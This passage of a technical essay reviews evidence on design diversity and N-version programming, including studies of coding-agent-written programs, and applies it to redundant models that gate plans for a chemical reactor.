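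The benefit of a second program also shrinks as the system handles more inputs. The second program cuts the risk of failure 64-fold over a single input, about 10-fold over 10,000 inputs, and only 3.5-fold in the very long run, when the risk depends only on whether the pair has any shared failure. A gate that checks thousands of plans is closer to the long-run case.

The experiment is only weak evidence for or against forcing diversity. Popov and colleagues call the use of two universities "a very weak form" of forced diversity, since nobody told the Virginia students to work differently from the Irvine students. No one has published the figures for pairs from the same university, so it is unknown how much of the 64-fold gain came from pairing across universities.

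### The same problem, given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They used the original specification and deliberately varied the agent software (five products, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex), the language model inside it (23 models) and the programming language (Pascal, Python or Rust). Each of the 69 configurations attempted one program, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

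On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two of the others failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts about 115. This comparison understates the correlation between the programs' failures, because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and most of the 115 expected coincidences are chance overlaps with it. Without that program, the expected number drops to about 31, but at least 419 coincidences remain. The programs within each of the three languages failed together on 419 inputs, and the removed program was written in only one language.

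One mistake in geometry caused most of this. Two of the fifteen conditions that a program must check depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three and is much larger when the triangle is flat. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

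The error always runs in that direction. In a gate, it would be dangerous if a "doesn't fit" verdict let a plan through, and a false alarm if that verdict blocked the plan.

Changing the language made little difference to this mistake, because a programmer who believes that the circumcircle is the right circle will compute it in any language. Ron and colleagues could compare two programs' failures only where both had failed at least once. Of the 146 such pairs written in different languages, 81 (55 per cent) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 40 of 64 pairs (63 per cent) in the same language. The gap was similar for agents, with 55 per cent of pairs from different agents failing identically and 65 per cent of pairs from the same agent. The forced differences reduced the overlap somewhat, but most of it remained.

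Ron and colleagues blame the specification for most of the errors, but their own analysis of the faults only partly supports this. Two conditions about the angle between points are ambiguous because the specification doesn't say whether to measure the inside angle or the reflex angle. Under the prescribed rounding rule, the two can give different answers when the values are extremely close. But the circumcircle mistake, which did far more damage, is simply bad geometry. Shape of Code notes that people often blame the shared specification for common mistakes, but that there seems to be no published study of how much it contributes. The sceptics' claim that shared errors come from the problem itself is therefore better supported than their claim that they come from the specification.

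The errors also depended on which agent wrote the program. All eleven Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests ran on the million inputs without a failure, while every other agent produced some faulty programs. Any pair that included a Codex program would have had no shared failures on these inputs. A manager couldn't have known that beforehand, but a rule that spread the versions across agents would have picked a Codex program more often than a free choice that happened to favour another agent. This is the argument for forcing diversity as insurance, and the experiment doesn't undermine it.

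### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and combined each group's outputs by vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The single bad program makes the result look better than it otherwise would. Its 10,469 failures account for 218 of the average of 387, which is more than half. The other 47 programs average 173, and 131 is about a quarter lower than that. Outvoting a program that fails once in a hundred inputs helps, but a longer acceptance test would also have caught it.

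In a rough reconstruction that matches the published totals exactly, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, presumably because of the circumcircle, and two others both failed on a separate ten. A vote of three programs goes wrong on the 419 inputs when at least two of them have the mistake, which is true of 31 per cent of the groups. By comparison, 37.5 per cent of the individual programs have it. On these figures, voting reduced failures from the shared mistake by only about a sixth, and most of its benefit came from outvoting programs that were wrong on their own.

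An all-must-approve rule does better here, though, as before, it raises more false alarms. On the same reconstruction, fewer than 5 per cent of the groups consist entirely of programs with the mistake, so the average would be about 20 joint failures in a million inputs, compared with 131 for the vote. A mistake shared by a third of the builders therefore harms a majority vote much more than it harms a unanimous one.

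Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs, counting a pair as failing only when both programs failed. They had 14 language models write programs for three small mathematical problems in four languages, and compared these with human-written programs from an online contest site that predate such models. Combining AI-written programs could improve reliability, especially when the programs came from different groups, though the gain depended on the problem, the language and the generation settings. They too conclude that correlated failure remains.

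### Mixing models, languages and prompts

The launch interceptor is a single problem with some difficult geometry, so it may be unrepresentative. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve language models each wrote five solutions to every problem for each combination of five programming languages and three prompts. One prompt only stated the task, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41 per cent of solutions that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, about 20 of which were edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

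They wanted to know how much of the theoretical benefit of voting is left once failures are correlated. Their measure, which they call redundancy effectiveness, is

(reliability of the group − average reliability of its members) / (reliability the group would have if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

Reliability here is the chance of passing every test for a problem. Suppose three programs are each right 88 per cent of the time, and a vote among them would be right 93 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but is actually right 90 per cent of the time. Voting has gained 2 of the 5 points it would gain under independence, so the measure is 0.4. A value of 1 means that voting gains as much as it would if failures were independent, and 0 means that it gains nothing.

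Across all groups, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and to 0.91 with five. These increases were 43% and 44% of the possible gain, respectively.

| What the group's members share or mix | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
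| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different language models helps most, and all twelve models did better when grouped with other models than with copies of themselves. Using different programming languages helps somewhat. Using different prompts does almost nothing, even though one prompt explicitly asked for an unusual approach. Telling copies of one AI system to think differently therefore seems unlikely to produce much diversity.

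The rows overlap, though, because a group whose members all use Python can still contain three different models. The 0.37 therefore already includes the benefit of mixing models. For the same reason, the "mixed" columns nearly all describe the same sort of group, one mixed in every respect, and none exceeds 0.44. Random mixing achieves less than half of what independence would give, and going from three programs to five doesn't help. Choosing the partners deliberately works better. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five, but one pair of weak models did worse with five programs than its members did alone.

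Even so, no pair beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, had 0.97. This is partly because voting lets two worse programs overrule a better one, a weakness the all-must-approve rule doesn't have.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs' failures were more correlated on edge cases, where correlation matters more. They compared the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. The excess averaged 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Mixing models also helped more on edge cases, where the gap between same-model and different-model pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.36 on ordinary tests.

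### One cause behind many failures

Programs that fail on different inputs may still share the same error. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs for fifteen of the problems. In one problem, which asks how values on a grid connect, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the patterns had the same cause. The programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Small differences in the code determined which tests failed as a result.

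In another problem, 254 programs counted step by step instead of using a direct formula, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models never made this error.

A gate can fail in the same way. Suppose the reactor's jacket now removes 8 kilowatts per degree, so any plan that releases more than 360 kilowatts takes the contents above 70 °C. Builder A's model uses the manufacturer's figure of 10 and passes plans up to 450 kilowatts. Builder B's model uses last year's measurement of 9 and passes plans up to 405. Both builders have made the same mistake of treating the jacket's cooling rate as constant. If the test plans all release between 410 and 440 kilowatts, B's model catches everything that A's misses, and the pair looks reliable. But both models approve a plan that releases 390 kilowatts, which overheats the vessel.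 Another year of scale buildup would widen the range in which they fail together, even if neither model changed.

So a low rate of coincident failure in tests is reassuring only if the tests are broad. The 1986 programs showed the opposite mismatch, with unrelated faults causing failures on the same inputs. A reviewer therefore can't tell how often two models will fail together just by comparing their mistakes, or whether they share a mistake just by comparing their failures.

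### How far this carries over to world models

All these experiments concern programs with a fixed specification and a known right answer. Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for independence because nothing in them is vague, and think that if diversity doesn't appear there, it is unlikely to appear in messier work. That is plausible where errors come from ambiguity, but a short, precise task also leaves few ways to approach it. Two people who model a reactor have to decide what to include, how finely to divide the vessel and which measurements to trust, so they have far more room to make different mistakes, and also more room to leave out the same thing.

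The experimenters also imposed only mild differences, varying the university, the programming language, the AI system and the wording of the prompt. Nobody gave one builder different data or withheld a source that the others had. Every agent in the study by Ron and colleagues received the same specification and the same 15 worked examples. Writing a formula in Rust instead of Pascal doesn't make the programmer think about the problem differently, whereas building a hybrid automaton might. The studies are therefore strong evidence against mild forms of forcing but provide little evidence about stronger ones.

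The AI results will also become outdated. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, but left out the largest systems, partly because of the cost. Ron and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the developers have since released stronger ones, which may well use the right circle. Ron and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so another run would give different counts. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. However, several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, and on the edge cases they did so more than programs from weaker models did.

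## The case for free choice of method or one well-made model

If telling builders to use different methods removes few of their shared errors, the drawbacks of doing so matter more. Some objectors would keep the builders separate but let each choose a method. They argue that people differ enough without being told to, and that a manager who prescribes methods will force somebody to use a bad one. Others would spend all the money on a single model.

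### What a prescribed method costs

Programming languages give a simple example of the drawback of forcing diversity. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compared nine experiments in which teams wrote several versions of a program. Programmers tended to make fewer faults in strictly structured languages such as Ada, and did worst in assembler, which is close to machine code. But the choice of language had little to do with how often versions shared a fault. Assigning Ada to one team and assembler to another therefore tends to produce a worse second program with little protection against shared faults.

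The same could happen with the reactor. Suppose builder B has modelled heat transfer with differential equations for twenty years, and the manager insists on a hybrid automaton. B may spend the first month learning the notation instead of asking the operators about the jacket.

Builders who choose their own methods can still produce different work. Littlewood and colleagues describe the hope that natural variation between people and their circumstances will be enough. Bishop reports that teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. All the faults found by running the programs against each other came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. But the teams interpreted the requirements differently, so five faults appeared in only one version and two appeared in two of the three. The project also used two specifications and two languages, so free choice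 can't explain all the differences.

Popov and colleagues' theorem favours free choice only if builders pick the better process often enough, but experienced people working in their own field may well do so.

### Same data, different answers

The best evidence that people differ without being told to comes from studies in which many teams analysed the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates, given as odds ratios where 1 means no difference, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, and neither their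 expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread.

In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams tested the same nine yes-or-no hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On a typical hypothesis, about one team in five disagreed with the majority. Some teams disagreed even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar.

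So diversity can arise without being forced, at least in the answers. It is harder to say whether that diversity would protect a reactor, because neither study had a known right answer against which to count shared errors. All the teams also used the same data, so a flaw in the data would have affected every analysis.

Suppose three builders choose their own methods and estimate the jacket's cooling at 7.6, 8.1 and 8.5 kilowatts per degree, when the true figure is 8. A plan that releases 370 kilowatts would heat the contents to 71 °C, over the limit. The third model approves the plan, but the other two block it. Now suppose the builders all relied on records from the plant's first months and estimated 9.5, 10 and 10.4. The spread is the same, but the models predict between 61 and 64 °C and all three approve the plan.

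Spread that is only noise can therefore still help under the all-must-approve rule, because the most pessimistic model determines the result. It helps only if some of the builders come close to the truth or err on the cautious side. It can also block safe plans. The first builder's model would block a plan that releases 350 kilowatts, even though the temperature would actually reach a safe 69 °C. Many of the disagreements between the brain-scan teams may have arisen in the same way, from similar estimates falling on opposite sides of a threshold.

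### One budget, one model

Those who would build only one model argue from cost. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, accepts that extra versions of a program improve reliability but argues that the improvement is too small to be worth the money. Popov and colleagues quote the post as an example of the mistaken belief that Knight and Leveson's experiment proved diversity useless, which is a little unfair because the post's objection is about value for money.

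The post relies on a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides adapted from Sha's own, gives the reasoning. More complex programs are harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. Sha expresses this as

R = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

where R is the chance that a program runs for time *t* without failing, *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. A manager who splits the budget three ways gives each version a third of the effort, which triples its failure rate. The slides conclude that diversity doesn't win.

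The formula supports this only for fairly unreliable programs. Suppose the whole budget buys one version that fails on 10 per cent of missions. Each of three cheaper versions would fail on 27 per cent, and a majority vote among them would fail on 18 per cent even if their failures were independent, so the single version is better. But if the single version fails on 2 per cent of missions, the cheaper versions fail on 5.9 per cent and the vote, under the same assumption, on 1.0 per cent. The two options are equally good when the single version fails on about 4.4 per cent. If only one of the three versions has to work, three independent versions are better unless the single one would fail on nearly a third of missions or more.

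Now suppose the reactor's owner can buy three ordinary world models that each give the wrong verdict on 10 per cent of plans, or spend the same money on one model that is wrong on 2 per cent. This is generous to the single model, because Sha's formula predicts that tripling the effort would reduce 10 per cent only to about 3.4 per cent. If the three models' errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability

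3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The single model errs less often than the majority vote, 2 per cent of the time compared with 2.8. But if all three models must approve a plan, an unsafe plan gets through only when all three miss the danger, which happens with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. That is one-twentieth of the single model's rate. The same rule blocks 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, of safe plans, while the single model blocks 2 per cent.

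The 0.1 per cent figure also assumes that the models err independently. Suppose instead that some unsafe plans involve a danger that all three builders overlooked, like the side reaction, and that the models err independently only on the rest. Each model still misses 10 per cent of unsafe plans overall.

| Unsafe plans that all three builders overlook | Majority vote passes | All-must-approve rule passes | Single model passes |
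|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 2% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% |

A shared blind spot covering 2 per cent of unsafe plans removes all the advantage of requiring unanimity, even though the correlation between any two models' errors is then only about 0.18.

The last column assumes that the expensive model doesn't have the blind spot. If its builder also overlooks those plans, then in the third row it must be right about every other plan to stay at 2 per cent, and in the last two rows 2 per cent is impossible. A single model therefore does better only if the extra money pays for something that reveals the side reaction, such as a chemical analysis of the feed, rather than for finer equations or more careful code.

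### How much better one version has to be

Les Hatton, a software researcher, argued in a 1997 article for building several versions of a program rather than one good one. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his argument that a vote among three versions of ordinary quality improves reliability more than a state-of-the-art process improves a single version, even though versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Hatton also argued that the advantage of voting grows as the versions get better.

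Littlewood and colleagues tested this last claim on two sets of programs. They took the 27 programs from the 1986 experiment and removed the worst ones first, to imitate a better process. They also used the 20 NASA programs, which researchers had run with different simulated sensor failures. The table gives some of their results, in failures per million inputs.

| Programs | Average single version | Average vote of three | Ratio |
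|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 1986, worst 4 removed | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 1986, worst 10 removed | 58 | 1.0 | 59 |
| 1986, worst 15 removed | 17 | 0.2 | 92 |
| NASA, hardest conditions | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |
| NASA, second hardest | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| NASA, third hardest | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| NASA, easiest | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |

The ratio is how many times more reliable than an ordinary version a single good version must be to match the vote. As the programs improve, the ratio rises unevenly in the 1986 data, which supports Hatton, but tends to fall in the NASA data. Under the easiest conditions, a single version with a third of the ordinary failure rate would fail 13 times, compared with 18 for the vote.

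Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was meant to answer this question. The NASA figures are particularly indirect evidence because the programs' reliability changed with the conditions, without anyone improving the programs. But they are right that the dependence between versions can grow or shrink as the versions improve, and that it is hard to predict which. A manager therefore can't assume that several ordinary versions are always the better buy.

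### Boeing's 777

Aircraft makers have made this choice differently. The Airbus A320, A330 and A340 use diverse flight-control software, although the authorities didn't rely on that diversity when they certified the aircraft. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, citing Yeh's *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (1998), Boeing objected that it would require limits on communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

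Pilgrim (2002), an engineer at the company that supplied the flight computers, says in the newsgroup post *Boeing 777* that the original plan was to use three languages, C, Ada and PL/M. The supplier ended up using a subset of Ada on three different types of processor. Boeing therefore kept diversity in the hardware but gave it up in the application software.

Boeing's good reason also applies to world models. If the manager stops builder B from talking to the engineer who knows about the impurity, B is more likely to leave out the side reaction.

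Using different processors protects against faults in the processors, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. A number grew too large for the software to handle, and the active unit shut down. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

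Johnson and Holloway describe a 2005 upset on a Boeing 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia. A serious software fault in the air data unit let it use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the unit passed the results to the primary flight computer and the autopilot. Three differently written programs in the flight computer would all have received the same bad data. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether Boeing was right to use a single program there, but it does show that one flawed input can make every version fail, however many there are.

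### Knowing which model is the good one

A manager who buys a single model may not get one as good as the model in the example. Nogueira and colleagues' best single language model beat every pair, but they could identify it only after testing all twelve. Acceptance tests may not show whether a model is good either. The worst of the 1986 programs failed on nearly 1 per cent of inputs, and a program that bad would still pass 200 random tests about one time in seven.

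The answer in the budget example changes if there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the expensive model turns out no better than an ordinary one, which is wrong on 10 per cent of plans. The expensive model's average error rate is then above 2.8 per cent, and a majority vote of three independent ordinary models does better.

Bishop makes a similar calculation about whether a program contains any faults. If each version has a 90 per cent chance of being fault-free, a majority vote of three has at most a 2.8 per cent chance of being faulty, compared with 10 per cent for a single program. At 50 per cent the vote and the single program are equally risky, and below that the vote is worse. Only 6 of the 27 programs from 1986 never failed, so a randomly chosen program had a 22 per cent chance of being one of them, but a group of three had a 13 per cent chance of containing at least two. Under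 the all-must-approve rule, one good model is enough, and a pair has a 40 per cent chance of containing one.

Bishop admits that this comparison ignores the money saved by writing a single program, which could pay for more testing. But testing has diminishing returns. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers must see about 4,600 situations in a row without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand situations. A reactor that runs one new plan a day would need more than twelve years to do this. Showing that a model is wrong no more than 2 per cent of the time would take about 230 plans, or under eight months. But operators would run only the plans they were willing to run, so the results would tell them little about how often the model passes unsafe ones.

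A second model can also help to test the first. Bishop reports that researchers found 31 of the 33 distinct faults in the European reactor protection program by running three versions against each other. In the launch interceptor programs, the same method found only 18 of 27, as many as more laborious methods did. Part of the cost of a second version can therefore be counted as testing, though comparing versions can't reveal a mistake they all share.

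The budget argument also assumes that money can be moved from one model to another. Littlewood and colleagues think it is weakest where each version is already as good as its makers can manage, or where a project combines existing products. A plant that already has a vendor's simulator and a university's research model gains nothing by throwing one away. When AI builds the models, extra ones cost little to produce, which weakens the argument further. But engineers who can check a model against the plant still have limited time, so the case for a single model is strongest where that check is the only way to find the error.

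Sha recommends backing up a complicated program with a simple one rather than relying on the complicated one alone. In his slides, Joe has to write a program that sorts a list. He knows a slow method well but has only a 50 per cent chance of getting a faster one right. Sha's solution is to run the fast program, check its output, and switch to the slow one if the check fails. The reactor could similarly have a detailed model for everyday planning and a simple one, with a deliberately low figure for the jacket, that takes over when the detailed model's predictions don't match the thermometer. The simple model would take little work to build because it only has to be safe.

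## Does a different modelling formalism change the errors?

Most of the experiments described so far varied the programming language, which did little to change what programmers believed about the problem. A modelling formalism could matter more, because it determines what the builder has to write down, such as the list of modes in a hybrid automaton. Writing this down might lead a builder to notice a danger they would otherwise overlook.

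### What each formalism makes easy to miss

Differential equations suit quantities that change smoothly. Let *Q* be the heat that the reaction releases, in kilowatts, and *T* the temperature of the contents. If it takes 2,000 kilojoules to warm the contents by one degree, and the clean jacket removes 10 kilowatts per degree, then

2,000 × d*T*/d*t* = *Q* − 10 × (*T* − 25)

This leaves out the extra heat from a faster reaction. At a steady 400 kilowatts the temperature settles at 65 °C, as before. The equation also gives the temperature before it settles. If extra feed raises *Q* to 700 kilowatts, the contents warm towards 95 °C and pass the 70 °C limit after about 36 seconds, so a 30-second surge is safe but a 60-second surge isn't.

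The equation is poorly suited to sudden events, such as a pump tripping or a crew shutting off the cooling water to clean the jacket. A builder can add them by changing the coefficients at chosen times, but the equation can be written without them. The typical mistake is to write down the 10 without considering what could change it.

Discrete-event models have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They describe a system as a series of events, with the simulated clock jumping from one to the next, which suits schedules, queues, breakdowns and repairs. For the reactor, the events might be a delivery arriving, the feed pump starting and the crew turning off the water. Such a model would easily show that a plan starts a new batch while the water is off. But nothing changes between events, so the model has no natural way to represent a continuously changing temperature, and the builder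 has to replace the heat balance with a rule such as "the vessel overheats if a surge lasts more than 36 seconds".

That rule is correct for a single surge starting at 65 °C. But a plan could have two 30-second surges 10 seconds apart, each of which passes the rule. By the equation, the contents reach 69.2 °C in the first surge, lose only 0.2 °C in the pause, and reach 72.6 °C in the second.

Builders who use equations have trouble with plans that clash with the cleaning, while builders who use events have trouble with repeated surges. If a change of formalism reduces shared errors, it does so because the two difficulty functions are high for different cases, which lowers their covariance.

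A hybrid automaton combines equations with switches between modes, so it could represent both the cleaning crew and the double surge if the builder has listed "water off" as a mode. But ten valves that can each be open or shut give 1,024 combinations, and a builder will leave out the ones that look unlikely.

Gradual change is also a problem. Suppose the automaton has a "normal cooling" mode at 10 kilowatts per degree and switches to "weak cooling" when the jacket's cooling drops below 8.5. If scale has reduced it to 8.6, the model stays in the normal mode and predicts 67 °C for a plan that releases 420 kilowatts, but the contents reach about 74 °C. The builder can avoid this by giving the normal mode a range from 8.5 to 10 and checking the worst value, though this causes more false alarms.

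Probabilistic programs represent uncertainty well. A builder who thinks that the jacket removes about 9 kilowatts per degree can write that as a normal distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 0.5. A plan that releases 390 kilowatts overheats the vessel if the true figure is below 8.67, which has a probability of about 25 per cent under that distribution. A model that used only the figure 9 would predict 68 °C and pass the plan.

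A modeller can easily make the mistake of drawing two numbers separately when they have a common cause. Suppose scale badly blocks the jacket on one day in 100, and the cooling pump is weak on one day in 100. If the program draws these separately, it will put both on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If dirty water causes both problems, they could coincide as often as once in 100 days. Rare combinations are also easy to miss, because a thousand runs have a 90 per cent chance of never producing a one-in-10,000 event.

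A learned simulator, usually a neural network fitted to records, needs no equations or modes, and it can reproduce effects that nobody has identified. If some past deliveries contained the impurity, and something in the logs distinguishes them, such as the supplier, the simulator might predict the heat of the side reaction even if none of its builders had heard of that reaction.

A simulator fitted to a plant's logs makes unreliable predictions for plans unlike those in the logs, and the logs of a well-run plant contain no overheating. Operators cut the feed when the vessel is warm, so the logs show low feed alongside high temperature. A simulator fitted carelessly to them could learn that increasing the feed cools the vessel.

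### What stays hard in any formalism

The side reaction is again the hard case, because in the other four formalisms the builder has to know about the impurity to include it. Listing deliveries as events helps a little, since the builder might wonder what happens if one of them is bad, but someone writing equations has to think of adding a term for unknown heat. Where the simulator does better, the improvement is due to its data as much as to its formalism.

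A mistake that both builders make can still do less harm if their models have different structures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, list this as one plausible way that forced diversity works. If both builders assume a clean jacket, the model with the "weak cooling" mode still has a rule for leaving the clean state, which a temperature alarm might trigger. But Littlewood and his co-authors also warn that a forced difference can be wasted, because it might remove the shared faults that rarely cause a failure and leave the ones that cause most failures.

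Some shared failures come from the output that the models have to compute. Bishop describes a follow-up to the European reactor protection project, in which researchers switched individual faults on and off in two programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused a coincident failure. Some pairs with no visible connection caused coincident failures far more often than independent faults would, and by strikingly similar amounts. This happened because the output was 1 if any of several conditions held, so an error in one condition could show only when all the others were 0. Since both programs received the same inputs, their errors became visible at the same moments.

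Suppose two models check plans for a gate that blocks any plan in which the temperature, pressure or liquid level exceeds its limit. Of the unsafe plans, 80 per cent break the pressure or level limit, and both models always catch these. The other 20 per cent break only the temperature limit, and each model misses one in ten of those, independently of the other. Each model then misses 2 per cent of unsafe plans, and both miss 0.2 per cent, which is five times the 0.04 per cent expected if they failed independently over all unsafe plans. Rewriting one model in another formalism leaves that factor at five, because both models still have to check the same three limits.

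More encouragingly, Bishop also found in this project that some pairs of faults never caused a coincident failure, because one program failed only by giving a 1 where the answer was 0, and the other only by giving a 0 where the answer was 1. If one builder's formalism leads only to false alarms, it can't contribute to a shared dangerous error. The automaton that checks the worst value in its range tends to err towards false alarms, at least for the jacket. That seems a better reason to pick a formalism than difference for its own sake, though the false alarms still have to be tolerable.

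### Picking a formalism because it fits

Engineers already combine formalisms, though for a different purpose. Hans Vangheluwe, Pieter Mosterman and Juan de Lara developed multi-paradigm modelling in the early 2000s. In this approach, engineers model every part of a system explicitly, using the formalism and level of detail that suit it best. For the reactor, that might mean differential equations for the vessel, a state diagram for the feed controller and a discrete-event model for the deliveries and the cleaning crew.

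The parts then have to run together, either in separate simulators that exchange values at agreed times or after translation into one common formalism. Vangheluwe mapped the known translations, many of which lead to DEVS, a general discrete-event formalism that Bernard Zeigler introduced in the 1970s. Even the heat equation can be translated this way. The translated model produces an event each time the temperature crosses the next whole degree, whereas an ordinary solver would compute the temperature second by second. De Lara and Vangheluwe also built a tool, AToM³, in which the user describes a formalism as a model and writes the translations as rules. Later researchers applied the approach to software-controlled machines, such as cars and power plants.

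Multi-paradigm modelling isn't meant to make errors independent. The combined model contains one model of the vessel, one of the controller and one of the crew. If the vessel model has the wrong figure for the jacket, no other part contradicts it, and translating the model into DEVS preserves the error. Multi-paradigm modelling shows that builders can work in several formalisms within one project and connect the results, but it doesn't show whether two whole models of the reactor, in two formalisms, would miss different plans.

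Its rule even conflicts with forcing diversity. If differential equations are the best fit for heat, a second formalism for the same vessel will fit worse. Littlewood and Strigini report an experiment in which programmers had to write a control program in Prolog, a language for stating logical relations. They used it to imitate an ordinary step-by-step program, which was "probably a pure loss" of reliability with no serious gain in diversity. A builder who dislikes hybrid automata can likewise draw one mode and put the usual equation inside it.

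### C, Pascal and six languages

Littlewood and Strigini expect little benefit from switching between similar notations. C and Pascal differ mainly in the slips they allow. In C, for example, a programmer who means to compare two values with "==" can type "=" and overwrite one of them, which is much harder to do in Pascal. They think differences in style matter more, such as that between a specification that lists properties the output must have and one that lists operations to carry out. They also cite a 1995 study in which picking people with different personalities brought no benefit but giving them different techniques did.

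The best numbers nevertheless come from programs written in C and Pascal. Popov and colleagues took contest programs for a problem called Factovisors, which asks whether one whole number divides the factorial of another. They kept programs that failed on at most 1 per cent of inputs. Faults were present in 45 of the 217 C programs and 3 of the 29 Pascal programs. They compared pairs drawn from the whole pool with pairs containing one program in each language. A pair counts as having "failed together" if it did so at least once in testing, so the figures are shares of pairs, not failure probabilities.

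| | Pairs | Both programs faulty | Failed together | Share of all pairs | Share of faulty pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, as published | 30,381 | 1,176 | 705 | 2.3% | 60% |
| One C, one Pascal | 6,293 | 135 | 102 | 1.6% | 76% |
| Same language only | 23,842 | 993 | 555 | 2.3% | 56% |

The free-choice row includes the mixed pairs and, judging by the totals, each program paired once with itself. The last row excludes both.

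Forcing lowered the share of pairs that failed together from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, but only because the Pascal programs were half as likely to have a fault (10 per cent against 21). Among pairs in which both programs had a fault, 40 per cent escaped a shared failure under free choice, but only 24 per cent did with one program in each language. The faults therefore overlapped more across the two languages than within one, the opposite of what forcing is supposed to achieve. With that knowledge, a manager would have done better to ask for two Pascal programs, which would have failed together in at most 3 of 406 pairs (0.7 per cent).

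I wouldn't rely on the 24 per cent, since it comes from three Pascal programs, each of which accounts for a third of the faulty mixed pairs. The data do illustrate Popov and colleagues' argument that forcing diversity can protect against a worse process even when it doesn't reduce the overlap in errors.

Comparing programs that are equally reliable on average gives a cleaner test of whether their failures overlap. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) made such a comparison in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, using thousands of first attempts in C, C++ and Pascal at three contest problems, including Factovisors. They discarded the worst programs in each language until the three pools had the same average failure probability, then calculated how often pairs would fail together.

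When the programs in a pool had failure probabilities above about 3 per cent, pairs failed almost independently and the choice of language made no difference. Below about 1 per cent, failures became dependent, and a pair was only 10 to 100 times more reliable than a single program. In that range, pairs of C or C++ with Pascal were at least as reliable as the other pairs.

Van der Meulen and Revilla could explain the difference on one of the problems. Mistakes in "for" loops, which repeat a step a set number of times, were rare in Pascal and common in the other two languages. This is probably because a C programmer writes the starting value, the stopping test and the step by hand, while a Pascal programmer writes only the first and last values. As with the reactor, though on a much smaller scale, the notation handles a task where people make mistakes, so the situations that depended on that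 task are no longer hard.

On Factovisors, the mixed pairs did extremely well once the pools were very good, because the last faulty Pascal programs failed on different inputs from the last C and C++ ones. This contradicts the table above, which covers the same problem. Few Pascal programs were left by then, and van der Meulen and Revilla advise readers to treat the result with caution. They say their evidence overall is not strong enough for a definite conclusion, and I think that is true of both studies.

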